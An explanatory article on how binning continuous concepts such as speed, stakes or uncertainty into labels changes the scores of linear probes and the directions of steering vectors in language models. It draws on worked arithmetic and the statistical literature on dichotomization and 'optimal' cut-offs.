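# How the cut-offs used to bin continuous concepts affect probing and steering results

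## What happens when a continuous quantity is turned into labels?

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. Two of its most common tools, linear probes and steering vectors, usually need labelled examples, such as true and false statements, or requests that a chatbot refused and requests that it answered. Some properties divide naturally into such groups, but speed, length, uncertainty and risk come in degrees. To study these with probes or steering vectors, researchers often first decide where "low" ends and "high" begins. The value that separates two labels is a cut-off, and a range of values that share a label is a bin. Researchers choose cut-offs in different ways, sometimes just for convenience, and their choice may change what they conclude about the network.

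### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. For each input, every layer computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers), called an activation, at each token position. The model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has 29 activations at each position, one from the input stage and one from each of 28 layers, and each activation is 2,048 numbers long.

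A linear probe is a second, far smaller model that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input or output from activations, using nothing more than a weighted sum. For a property with two labels the usual choice is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w · h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into a probability p between 0 and 1 that the case is "high". Training looks for the w and b that minimise a loss, which *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives in full:

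−(1/N) Σ ( yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ) + α‖w‖²

There are N examples, and yᵢ is 1 for a "high" case and 0 for a "low" one. The sum grows when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The last term, with strength α, keeps the weights small so that the probe does not memorise its examples, which is a risk when an activation has thousands of entries and there are only hundreds of examples. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024) used 512 examples per concept.

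This loss depends on the continuous quantity only through the label y. If a researcher sets the cut-off for "fast" at 50 km/h, cars at 51 and 130 km/h are both labelled 1, while a car at 49 km/h and a pedestrian are both labelled 0.

Steering vectors serve to change a model's output. While the model runs, the researcher replaces an activation h with h + cv, where v is the steering vector and c sets its strength. The simplest way to find v is the difference in means:

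v = (1/m) Σ hᵢ − (1/n) Σ hⱼ

where i runs over the m "high" examples and j over the n "low" ones. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used a version with matched pairs, in which the same question ends once with the desired answer and once with its opposite. With pairs, the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) still builds its vectors this way. Another method, principal component analysis of paired differences, subtracts the two activations in each pair and takes the direction along which those differences vary most.

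Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that adding the mean of differences to the "low" activations leaves a smaller average squared distance to their "high" partners than adding any other single vector. It also performed best on all seven behaviours they tested by multiple choice in a Llama chat model. For refusal, steering with the mean of differences gave the target answer an average probability of 88%, compared with 79% for a vector made from a classifier's weights and 64% for one from principal component analysis. But the theorem takes the two groups as given, so if a cut-off created them, the vector is optimal for that cut-off and not necessarily for others.

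### Ten road users, labelled three ways

Suppose a sensor records the speeds of ten road users. The speeds are invented but fit the rough averages in *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024), which are about 5 km/h for pedestrians, 25 km/h for cyclists and 43 km/h for vehicles. The table shows the labels under a median split, under the fixed cut-offs of 25 and 50 km/h that Taş and Wagner chose for their driving models, and under a design that keeps only the three slowest and three fastest road users.

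| Road user | Speed (km/h) | Median split (cut-off 29) | Cut-offs at 25 and 50 | Top and bottom three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4 | low | low | low |
| Pedestrian | 6 | low | low | low |
| Cyclist | 18 | low | low | low |
| Car | 23 | low | low | dropped |
| Cyclist | 27 | low | moderate | dropped |
| Car | 31 | high | moderate | dropped |
| Car | 38 | high | moderate | dropped |
| Car | 46 | high | moderate | high |
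| Car | 54 | high | high | high |
| Car | 67 | high | high | high |

Only five of the ten examples keep the same label under every set of cut-offs. The car at 46 km/h goes from high to moderate and back to high, and the cyclist at 27 km/h goes from low to moderate and is then excluded. The median split separates that cyclist from the car at 31 km/h, though their speeds differ by only 4 km/h, and gives the cars at 31 and 67 km/h the same label.

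The cut-offs also change the groups used to compute a difference in means. The "high" group is on average 31.6 km/h faster than the "low" group under the median split, 47.8 km/h faster under the fixed cut-offs with moderate cases left out, and 46.3 km/h faster when only the top and bottom three are kept. If activations varied linearly with speed and with nothing else, the choice of cut-offs would change only the length of v, not its direction. But real groups also differ in other ways. Keeping only the top and bottom three removes the one slow car, so every "low" case is a pedestrian or a cyclist and every "high" case is a car, and a probe could score perfectly by detecting cars.

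### The choices that "binning" hides

Turning a continuous quantity into labels means choosing how many cut-offs to use, where to put them and how to code the resulting groups. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms*, a review of statistical methods, lists all three choices as open issues and adds that using only two groups makes it impossible to detect a non-linear relationship. Work on activations also involves deciding whether to drop the middle of the range and whether to bin the test data too.

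Researchers were already free to choose the number of bins in some of the earliest probing work, which tested for sentence length. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained classifiers to predict how many words a sentence had from the single vector a network had compressed it into. They sorted the word counts into eight bins, most of which spanned four words (5 to 8, 9 to 12 and so on), though the last ran from 34 to 70. Always guessing the most common bin gave 20.1% accuracy. Vectors from an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reached 82 to 87% once they were large enough, and plain averages of word vectors reached 45 to 65%. Two years later, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, cited that task as their model but used six bins of equal width, on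 sentences of 5 to 28 words. Because the bins differ, the accuracies in the two papers would not be directly comparable even if the networks were the same.

Accuracy over such bins also counts all mistakes equally. Putting an eight-word sentence in the 9-to-12 bin lowers accuracy as much as putting it in the 34-to-70 bin. A categorical probe likewise treats bins as unrelated classes, whereas an ordinal probe uses their order and a regression probe predicts the number itself.

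Moving a cut-off can change how strong a relationship appears, as a medical example shows. *Dichotomization* relates body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms over squared height in metres) to high cholesterol, applying different cut-offs to the same people and measurements. With a cut-off at the median BMI of 27.1, the odds of high cholesterol are 1.5 times as high in the upper group as in the lower. With a cut-off at the 75th percentile, 31.4, the ratio falls to 1.1, which is close to no relationship. A researcher who searched for the largest ratio would find 1.9, at a BMI of 23.8.

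Dropping the middle of the range gives what psychologists call an extreme-groups design. To find a direction that governs how long a model reasons before it answers, *ThinkEdit* (2025) compares reasoning of more than 1,000 tokens with reasoning of fewer than 100. Von Rütte and colleagues likewise kept only the examples with the most extreme human ratings for humour, creativity and quality. This design avoids borderline cases, whose doubtful labels would add noise to both a probe and a mean, but its findings don't cover those cases.

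The test data determine whether the reported score reflects that drawback. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) filtered their evaluation sets by the same rule as their training set, so the probe's score excluded conversations of middling stakes. Their best design had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development sets. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random "high" case above a random "low" one, and guessing would give 0.5. A deployed monitor would also have to score the middling conversations, and the published figure doesn't show how it would rank them.

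### Where cut-offs come from

Some cut-offs are conventions. Health authorities settled on a BMI of 30 as the cut-off for obesity, as *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* recounts, and the round numbers in *ThinkEdit* also seem conventional. A conventional cut-off stays the same when the sample changes, which makes studies easier to compare. But it may leave one bin nearly empty, as in the table above, where only two road users exceed 50 km/h.

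Percentiles solve that problem, since a median split gives equal groups, but what counts as "high" then depends on the sample. If we add ten motorway cars travelling at 100 km/h or more to the ten road users, the median rises above 67 km/h and all ten original road users become "low".

An optimised split lets an algorithm choose. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, wanted to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. They turned it into two labels partly because their end goal was a yes-or-no prediction of whether an answer was correct, and partly to allow comparison with probes that already made such predictions. Their cut-off γ minimises

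Σ (x − mean of the low group)² + Σ (x − mean of the high group)²

where x is a case's semantic entropy, the left-hand sum covers the cases below γ and the right-hand sum those above it. Applied to the ten road users, the rule puts the cut-off between 31 and 38 km/h, with a total of 1,074 against 1,204 for the median split, and one car changes sides. The rule is sensitive to outliers. If the fastest car had been doing 130 km/h instead of 67, the best split would put that car alone in the "high" group and the other nine in the "low" one, while the median would not have moved at all.

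When no instrument measures a quantity, the number may come from a judge, often another language model. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, then dropped conversations rated 4 to 7 and those where GPT-4o rated its own confidence below 8. Labels made this way depend on the judge as well as the cut-off. If a different judge tended to give higher ratings, "8 or more" would pick out a different set of conversations.

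### What may depend on the cut-offs

Researchers use probes and steering vectors to conclude that a model encodes a concept, that the concept lies along a particular direction, and that moving activations along this direction controls the output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) connects these three conclusions through the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. However, one conclusion can hold when another fails, and a cut-off can affect each of them differently.

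Whether a concept counts as encoded depends on how it is defined. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the claim that a feature is linearly represented has no clear meaning until a researcher specifies the model, layer, feature and data. By their definition, a feature is linearly represented if some linear probe has an average error below a stated tolerance on those data. The definition of the feature includes the possible labels and the rule that assigns them. Moving a cut-off changes the rule, adding a bin changes the possible labels, and dropping examples from the middle of the range changes the data. Each change produces a different claim, which may be false even if the original was true.

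A 2023 study of a model trained on the board game Othello shows how much the choice of labels alone can change a conclusion about a model. Probes trained to tell black stones from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which might suggest that the model did not represent the board linearly. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. This example involves no cut-off, because a stone's colour is not a continuous quantity.

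Selecting which examples go into each group can change the direction. *Genesis Steering* (2026) tested this with a refusal vector. It ranked examples of refusal and of compliance by scores meant to predict whether a model had seen them in training, then built separate vectors from the top and bottom thirds. It measured separation by d′, the gap between the two group means along the vector divided by the spread within the groups. For the score with the largest effect, on Tülu-3-8B, d′ was 3.57 with the top third and 3.29 with the whole pool. This modest gain is hard to attribute to training membership, because the score predicted membership poorly and its extremes also differed in length and register. Keeping only the extremes of a score also selects for other traits correlated with that score.

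A successful probe shows that a boundary in activation space separates the labels. Whether the model uses that direction is "a separate question", as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* puts it, so claims about controlling the output need their own evidence. For example, von Rütte and colleagues could detect appropriateness (complying with harmless requests and refusing toxic ones) with about 90% accuracy in the late layers of Llama-2-chat, but they could not steer models towards it.

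The evidence conflicts on whether well-separated groups lead to better steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 36 datasets, steering worked better where d′ was high. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours between the size of the activation difference and steering success. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement, because d′, unlike the raw difference, accounts for the spread within each group. Using extreme groups also makes separation hard to interpret. Measured on speed itself, the ten road users have a d′ of 2.6 under the median split and 5.0 when only the top and bottom three are kept, and the increase comes entirely from leaving out the middle four.

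## Why can a probe's score change when only the cut-off moves?

A probe's scores can change when only the labels change, as d′ did for the ten road users. Under simple assumptions, we can calculate the size of the change.

Take a probe that has already been trained. For each case it produces an output S, and each case also has a true value T, such as a speed. Put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that they are jointly normal, which means roughly that both follow bell curves and that the average S rises in a straight line with T. In the examples below the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.6. The model, the probe and its outputs stay the same throughout, and only the labels change. (Retraining the probe on new labels may also change its direction, which is a separate matter.)

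### A single cut-off lowers the correlation

Label a case 1 if T is above a cut-off c and 0 if it is not, and let p be the share of cases above c. The correlation between S and the label is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. S has a standard deviation of 1 and the label has one of √(p(1−p)). Since the average S at T = t is ρt, the covariance is

ρ ∫ t φ(t) dt, taken from c to infinity, which equals ρ φ(c)

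where φ(t) = e^(−t²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at t. The correlation after the cut is therefore

ρ × φ(c) / √(p(1−p))

Splitting a normally distributed concept at a cut-off c multiplies its correlation with a linearly related variable by φ(c)/√(p(1 − p)), where φ(c) is the standard normal density at c and p is the share of examples above c. At the median, this factor is 0.399/0.5 = 0.80, so a correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.48. With the cut-off at the top tenth, the factor is 0.1755/0.3 = 0.59, and the same correlation falls to 0.35.

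Psychologists have known about this factor for decades. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, used it to calculate how much data a split effectively discards. With 80 cases and a true correlation of 0.30, a researcher has a 78% chance of a statistically significant result. A median split cuts that to 57%, the same chance as with the original scale and only 50 cases. A cut-off one standard deviation from the mean, which researchers often choose to isolate "clear-cut" cases, is equivalent to discarding 55% of the sample. Psychologists mostly split the predictor, but the same formula applies when probing studies split the quantity to be predicted, because correlation is symmetrical.

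The loss grows if the probe's output also becomes a yes-or-no answer. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, give the correlation after median splits on both sides as 2 arcsin(ρ)/π, which turns 0.6 into 0.41. (Cohen had squared the single-split factor, which gives 0.38, and they correct the error.)

The correlation can also rise by chance in a small sample. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 cases from a population with a correlation of 0.3, and a median split raised the correlation in 24% of them. With 300 cases, this happened in only 4%. So a probe doing better on binned labels than on the raw quantity does not show that the bins suit the data, particularly if the test set is small.

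### Dropping the middle raises the score

For a median split, we can calculate AUROC exactly by comparing a random "high" case with a random "low" one. Draw two cases, with outputs S₁ and S₂ and true values T₁ and T₂. We need the chance that S₁ − S₂ is positive, that T₁ is above the median and that T₂ is below it. The difference S₁ − S₂ has a correlation of ρ/√2 with T₁ and the same correlation with −T₂, while T₁ and T₂ are independent. The chance that three jointly normal variables with mean 0 are all positive is 1/8 plus the sum of the arcsines of their three correlations divided by 4π. Dividing by 1/4, the chance that the first case is high and the second low, gives

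AUROC = 1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(ρ/√2)

This is 0.5 when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1, as it should be. When ρ is 0.6 it is 0.78.

Now keep only the top fifth and the bottom fifth. Their cut-offs lie 0.842 standard deviations above and below the mean. Within the top group T has mean m = φ(c)/p = 1.40 and variance v = 1 + cm − m² = 0.22, so S has mean ρm = 0.84 and variance 1 − ρ² + ρ²v = 0.72. The bottom group is its mirror image. The outputs of a random high case and a random low case therefore differ by 1.68 on average, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.72) = 1.20. If that difference is close to normal, then

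AUROC ≈ Φ(1.68/1.20) = Φ(1.40) = 0.92

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x. As a check on the approximation, the same steps for a median split give 0.780, against an exact 0.779.

The table shows the results of this arithmetic for four sets of labels, all with the same probe (ρ = 0.6). Accuracy is the highest that any rule based on S could achieve.

| Labels | Correlation with the label | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the larger group |
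|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half against bottom half | 0.48 | 0.78 | 70% | 50% |
| Top tenth against the rest | 0.35 | 0.82 | 90% | 90% |
| Top third against bottom third | 0.61 | 0.86 | 78% | 50% |
| Top fifth against bottom fifth | 0.70 | 0.92 | 84% | 50% |

Equally good representations could thus give an AUROC of 0.92 in one paper and 0.78 in another. McKenzie and colleagues left out conversations with middling stakes, so their score for high-stakes conversations calls for the same caution.

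Moving a single cut-off can raise one measure and lower another. For example, moving it from the median to the top tenth raises AUROC but lowers the correlation. AUROC rises because the mean true values of the two groups are now 1.95 standard deviations apart instead of 1.60. The correlation falls because it equals the gap in mean outputs multiplied by √(p(1−p)), where p is the fraction of examples above the cut-off, and this factor shrinks faster than the gap grows.

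*Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) describes the same inflation in psychology. Selecting equal shares from the two ends multiplies the variance of T by 1 + cφ(c)/p, which is 2.18 for the outer fifths. The correlation between S and T itself, without labels, then rises from 0.60 to 0.74, but the slope of S on T is still 0.6. The paper therefore recommends that researchers who use extreme groups report raw slopes, which stay unbiased if the relationship is linear. A formula from 1903 also converts the inflated correlation to its full-range value, though Preacher and colleagues had seen no recent study use it.

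Middling scores are not always the least reliable, though researchers often give that as a reason for dropping them. Preacher and colleagues modelled a 15-item questionnaire, defining reliability as the share of variance in scores that reflects real differences between people. Reliability was 0.42 in the middle half of the range and 0.35 in each outer quarter. Combining the two outer quarters raised it to 0.88, but only because the people in one differed so much from the people in the other, not because any individual score became more precise. A language model that rates stakes from 1 to 10 may not behave like a questionnaire, so its ratings would need to be tested separately.

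Extreme cases also do not always stay extreme when measured again. In another of their simulations, 1,000 people were measured twice, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two measurements. Of those in the outer thirds the first time, 81% were there the second time, and 37% of the middle third had moved to one of the outer thirds. If two runs of an AI judge also correlated at 0.9, an extreme-groups design would keep a noticeably different set of examples from each run.

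When researchers can measure only a limited number of cases, choosing them from the extremes makes an effect easier to detect. But if they have already measured the full range, discarding the middle usually makes an effect harder to detect. This applies to probing studies that already have activations for the full range.

### Accuracy depends on the sizes of the groups

The 90% accuracy in the table is barely better than always answering "low". Only a tenth of the cases are "high", so that answer is right 90% of the time, and the best rule based on this probe is right 90.3% of the time. The rule answers "high" only when S is above 2.14, which happens in fewer than 2% of cases, and it finds about a tenth of the high ones. At the median, the same probe is right 70% of the time, 20 points better than guessing. A reader who saw only the two accuracies would conclude that the probe works much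 better at the top tenth.

The number of bins also affects the score. Guessing is right half the time with two equal bins and an eighth of the time with eight, so an accuracy means little without the guessing rate. Adi and colleagues reported that rate for sentence length.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each group, doesn't reward a probe for guessing the larger group. The rule above has a balanced accuracy of about 55%. But balanced accuracy depends heavily on the decision point, the output above which the probe classifies an input as "high". Lowering that point from 2.14 to 0.47 raises balanced accuracy to about 74% but reduces plain accuracy to 73%.

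AUROC needs no decision point, and group sizes alone do not affect it. If a researcher deletes "low" cases at random until the groups are equal, the expected AUROC stays at 0.82. AUROC still depends on the cut-off, because the "high" group contains only the top tenth, and those cases are easier to tell from the rest than the top half is from the bottom half. Balancing the groups therefore makes accuracies easier to interpret but does not make scores at different cut-offs comparable.

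### Two bins hide the shape of the relationship

A second model's activations might differ only by whether a car is above or below the median speed, so that cars on the same side have the same activations apart from noise. With enough noise, a probe on this model could also have an AUROC of 0.78 on a median split, like the probe above. That test therefore can't distinguish the second model from the first, which represents speed by degrees.

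Other cut-offs distinguish the two representations. For the top fifth against the bottom fifth, the graded representation scores 0.92, while the two-sided one stays at 0.78 because its most extreme cases are no easier to classify than any others. For the top tenth against the rest, the graded representation scores 0.82 and the two-sided one only 0.65, because four in nine of the "low" cases are above the median and look exactly like the "high" ones in the two-sided representation. So a score that changes with the cut-off is not necessarily a defect of the probe. In this example, a score that stays the same when the middle cases are removed suggests a representation with only two levels.

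A split can also hide a relationship. Polley and Dignam (2021), in *Statistical Considerations in the Evaluation of Continuous Biomarkers*, use data on 605 breast cancer patients and a blood measure of inflammation. The risk of death followed a curve, and a model with a squared term showed a very strong association (p < 0.0001). With a median split, the risk was only 16% higher in the upper group, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.27). If activations along some direction rose and then fell as uncertainty increased, a probe limited to that direction could fail in the same way. Comparing only the least and most uncertain examples would not help, since their activations along that direction would be similar. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, notes that many statisticians prefer three or more groups for this reason.

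A successful split also doesn't show that the cases fall into two natural kinds. Some psychologists divide people into high and low scorers because they believe that two types of person exist. MacCallum and colleagues argue that the split assumes there are two types, and that a median split also assumes the types are equally common. Evidence for types has to come from methods that look for distinct clusters in the scores. Likewise, a probe trained on two bins is not enough evidence that a model has separate "confident" and "uncertain" states.

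### Searching for the best cut-off inflates the result

Cancer researchers have long chosen cut-offs by their results. *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (Altman, 1998) describes the usual procedure, in which the researcher tries each observed value of a tumour marker as a cut-off, tests whether survival differs between the patients above and below it, and reports the cut-off with the lowest p-value as "optimal". A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the marker were unrelated to survival. It is valid for a single test chosen in advance, but not when it is the lowest from many tests.

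In *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher tested how often searching for the best cut-off finds an effect that isn't there. They used survival times for 109 breast cancer patients and the share of each patient's tumour cells that were copying their DNA. They reassigned those shares to patients at random, which removed any real relationship with survival, and then searched for the best cut-off. The search produced a significant result in 44 of 100 repetitions, when about 5 would be expected if each repetition tested only one cut-off. Correcting for the search reduced the count to 5. In the unshuffled data, patients on one side of the best cut-off appeared to have more than twice the risk of those on the other, with p = 0.007, but the correction raised p to 0.123.

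More data would not have solved the problem. In simulations by Polley and Dignam, the false-positive rate hardly changed between 100 and 500 patients. It did rise with the number of candidate cut-offs. In samples of 300 patients, it went from 37% with 50 cut-offs to 43% with 300 cut-offs.

Cut-offs found in this way also tend to differ from study to study. Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994), in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*, found published "optimal" values from 2.6 to 15.0 for the same tumour measure, as Polley and Dignam recount. Searching for the best cut-off still produces misleading results. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* (2026) did this for a gene's activity in three groups of brain tumour patients. In one group, high activity seemed to raise the risk by 83% (p = 0.0041, or 0.094 after correction), and in another it seemed protective.

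A researcher who tries fifty cut-offs for a probe and reports the highest AUROC is doing much the same thing as a medical researcher who searches for the cut-off with the lowest p-value, although the error rates from medicine concern p-values and can't be applied directly to AUROC. Part of the gain is luck and will disappear on new data. *A simulation study of cross validation* found that searching for the best cut-off overestimated relative risk by about 10%, while cross-validation, which chooses the cut-off on one part of the data and measures the effect on another, underestimated it by at most 5%.

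The rest of the gain would persist on fresh data. In the example with ρ = 0.6, AUROC rises from 0.78 at the median to 0.82 for the top tenth and 0.90 for the top hundredth, even with unlimited data. A search for the highest AUROC would tend to choose a cut-off near the end of the range, where cases are easier to classify, and a held-out test set would confirm the higher score. The score would be correct for that cut-off but would give no new information about the representation. Choosing the cut-off from the continuous values alone, as Kossen and colleagues did for semantic entropy, avoids selecting for a high score.

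### The case for grouping

Some statisticians defend grouping for limited uses. In *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, Gelman and Park (2008) wanted to explain how income relates to voting in American elections to readers unfamiliar with regression. They compared the average vote in the upper third of incomes with the average in the lower third, and asked how much precision this lost. For a normally distributed predictor, the best split compares the top 27% with the bottom 27%, and is about as precise as a regression on 81% of the cases. A median split is about as precise as a regression on 63% of them. For a predictor spread evenly over its range, the figures are 89% for the best split and 75% for the median split.

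This is consistent with the warnings about extreme groups. Gelman and Park compare efficiency using a slope, which is the gap in the outcome divided by the gap in the predictor, and selecting the extremes widens both gaps together. AUROC isn't divided by the gap in the predictor, so their argument applies more to a difference in means than to a probe's score. Even for a difference in means, it assumes that the relationship is close to a straight line.

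Gelman (2015) published a reply from Gary McClelland, a critic of all such splits, in *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variables is a bad idea*. McClelland accepted that extreme groups beat a median split but argued that they use data less efficiently as the correlation rises. He thought the difference was too small to matter in practice for correlations below 0.5.

McClelland's more serious objection concerns correlated variables. Suppose an outcome depends on x but not on z, and x and z have a correlation of 0.5. Keeping only the cases that are extreme on both raises that correlation to 0.7, and in his simulation z then appeared to have an effect of 0.11. A study that binned both the speed and the size of vehicles, and kept only the extremes of each, could run into this problem. McClelland also pointed out that a regression can give the simple comparison Gelman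 and Park wanted, by fitting the line to all the data and reporting the predicted difference between the average high case and the average low one. Gelman replied that he too preferred to model the continuous data and regarded grouping as a convenience.

Grouping is easier to justify when the quantity has a real break in it. MacCallum and colleagues give the example of cigarettes smoked per day. Many people smoke none, so "smoker" and "non-smoker" are sensible labels, though they discard all differences among smokers. Cohen acknowledged that if the outcome jumps at a known point, a split there can even raise the correlation, but maintained that a curve fitted to all the data would work better.

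Some decisions require two groups, such as whether a doctor should treat a patient or whether a monitor should raise an alarm. For these cases, Polley and Dignam advise modelling the continuous relationship first, then choosing the cut-off from the shape of the fitted curve.

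## When does the direction found depend on the cut-off?

In the last section the probe stayed the same and only its labels changed. Researchers usually train a new probe, or compute a new difference in means, for each set of labels, so the direction can change too. Whether it changes depends largely on the path the average activation follows as the quantity rises.

### A straight path gives one direction

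Let m(t) be the average activation of the cases whose true value T is t. As t rises, m(t) traces a path through activation space. If that path is a straight line, then

m(t) = a + g(t)u

where a is a point on the line, u is its direction, and g(t) is a number that rises with t and gives the position along the line. The mean activation of a bin is a plus u times the bin's average of g. Subtracting one bin's mean from another's removes a and leaves

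v = (average g in the high bin − average g in the low bin) × u

The cut-offs affect only the number in brackets, so they change the length of v but not its direction. This is true for every pair of bins, however many bins there are and whether or not the researcher drops the middle. It is also true if the position along the line doesn't rise at a constant rate. If activations followed the logarithm of speed, going from 10 to 20 km/h would move them as far as going from 50 to 100, but every cut-off would still give the direction u.

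For a single cut-off, a covariance leads to the same result. As before, y is the 0/1 label and p the share of high cases. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean activations of the high and low groups. The overall mean is pμ₁ + (1−p)μ₀, so

Cov(h, y) = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1−p)μ₀) = p(1−p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

and therefore

v = μ₁ − μ₀ = Cov(h, y) / (p(1−p))

This identity holds for any data, whether or not the path is straight. On a straight path, Cov(h, y) equals Cov(g(T), y) times u, so it points along u. The covariance of h with T itself also points along u, so a researcher could find the direction without a cut-off.

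The vector's length can change a lot with the cut-off. If T is normally distributed and g(t) = t, a median split gives a vector 1.60 times as long as u, and comparing the top tenth with the rest gives one 1.95 times as long. These multiples are the gaps between group means from the last section. Comparing the top fifth with the bottom fifth gives a vector 2.80 times as long as u. At the same strength, adding this vector moves activations 1.75 times as far as adding the median-split vector.

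### Trained probes can share a direction too

A logistic probe learns its weights by minimising a loss, so the argument about means does not cover it. Li and Duan proved a separate result in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989). Suppose an outcome depends on the inputs h only through one weighted sum, w · h, plus chance. As the data grow, least squares, logistic regression and many similar methods will find the direction of w, though not its length, even if the assumed shape of the relationship is wrong. If speed depends on an activation only through w · h, then so does any label based on speed. Probes for the top half and the top tenth should then converge on the same direction.

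The loss must be convex and have a proper minimum. For every other direction b, the average of b · h among cases with the same w · h must also be a linear function of w · h. Inputs with a normal distribution meet this second condition, as do inputs with any other distribution whose contours are ellipses. Dropping the middle of the range does not break it, because under these assumptions the chance of dropping a case depends only on w · h.

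Under the same assumptions, a theorem in Li's *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction* (1991) implies that the path of the average activation is also straight. It runs along Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Changing the cut-off therefore doesn't change the direction of either the difference in means or the probe's weights, although these two directions generally differ.

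Real activations may not meet the condition. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, note that least squares can then miss the direction however much data there is, and they derive a bound on the error. Activations may still come close to meeting the condition because they have many dimensions. Hall and Li (1993), in *On almost Linearity of Low Dimensional Projections from High Dimensional Data*, found that high-dimensional data come close to meeting it, and Leeb (2013) restates their result as holding under certain regularity conditions. But part of Hall and Li's work concerns directions selected at random, so it may not apply to a model's direction for speed, which comes from training. A data set that mixes code with prose may also form clusters, which Li advised separating before the analysis.

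Most probes on activations are trained with a penalty on large weights, which Li and Duan's result does not cover. In least squares with a single cut-off, a fixed penalty tilts the direction by the same amount wherever the cut-off lies, but in logistic regression the tilt may vary with the cut-off.

### A curved path gives many directions

Suppose instead that an activation has two entries, t and t², and that T takes all values from 0 to 1 equally often. The path starts out flat and becomes steeper. If a researcher cuts the range into thirds, the mean activations are (0.167, 0.037), (0.500, 0.259) and (0.833, 0.704). From the low to the middle third, the first entry rises by 1/3 and the second by 2/9, so the direction between the means is at 33.7° to the first entry's axis. From the middle to the high third, the entries rise by 1/3 and 4/9, and the angle is 53.1°. From the low to the high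 third, both rise by 2/3, and the angle is 45°.

The table adds some other ways to divide the same cases.

| Groups compared | Angle of the difference in means |
|---|---|
| Low third and middle third | 33.7° |
| Middle third and high third | 53.1° |
| Low third and high third | 45.0° |
| Bottom half and top half | 45.0° |
| Bottom tenth and top tenth | 45.0° |
| Bottom tenth and the rest | 36.3° |
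| The rest and top tenth | 51.7° |
| Lowest tenth and second-lowest tenth | 11.3° |
| Second-highest tenth and highest tenth | 60.9° |

A median split and both extreme-groups designs give exactly the same direction, even though the path bends everywhere. On this curve, any two groups that mirror each other around the middle of the range give a direction of 45°. A researcher who checks a median split against the top and bottom tenths could therefore wrongly conclude that the cut-offs don't matter. Comparing neighbouring bins reveals the bend, and narrower bins reveal more of it.

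Moving a single cut-off has a milder effect, because every case still counts. For any smooth path,

Cov(h, y) = ∫ m′(s) k(s) ds

where m′(s) is the direction of the path at the value s. With F(s) as the share of cases below s, the weight k(s) is F(s)(1 − F(c)) below the cut-off c and F(c)(1 − F(s)) above it. The difference in means thus averages the path's directions over the whole range, with the most weight at the cut-off. On the example curve the path itself turns from 0° to 63.4°, but a single cut-off can only move the result between 33.7° and 53.1°.

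The direction found depends on the sample as well as the rule for choosing cut-offs. If the sample contained only values from 0 to 0.5, a median split would give a direction of 26.6° instead of 45°.

A straight steering vector misses the middle third's mean because it cuts across the bend. Adding the full low-to-high vector to the low third moves its mean exactly onto the high third's mean. Adding half the vector moves it to (0.500, 0.370), but the middle third's mean is (0.500, 0.259). The second coordinate is too high, so half the vector does not turn low cases into typical cases from the middle third.

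### A second property can bend the path

A path can also bend because of the sample, even if the model represents the quantity along a straight line. For example, we can give each of the ten road users from earlier an invented activation with two entries. The first entry rises by 1 for every 25 km/h, and the second is 1 for a car and 0 for anything else. With cut-offs at 25 and 50 km/h, cars make up a quarter of the low bin, three quarters of the moderate bin and all of the high bin. The low-to-moderate vector points 28.8° away from the pure speed direction, and the moderate-to-high vector points 14.0° away. A median split gives 32.3°. If the sample contained only cars, every cut-off would give 0°.

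Here the second property changes mostly in the lower part of the range, so moving the cut-off reveals it. A property that rose steadily with speed over the whole range would add the same error at every cut-off. The direction would be stable but wrong, so stability across cut-offs cannot show that a vector contains only the intended concept.

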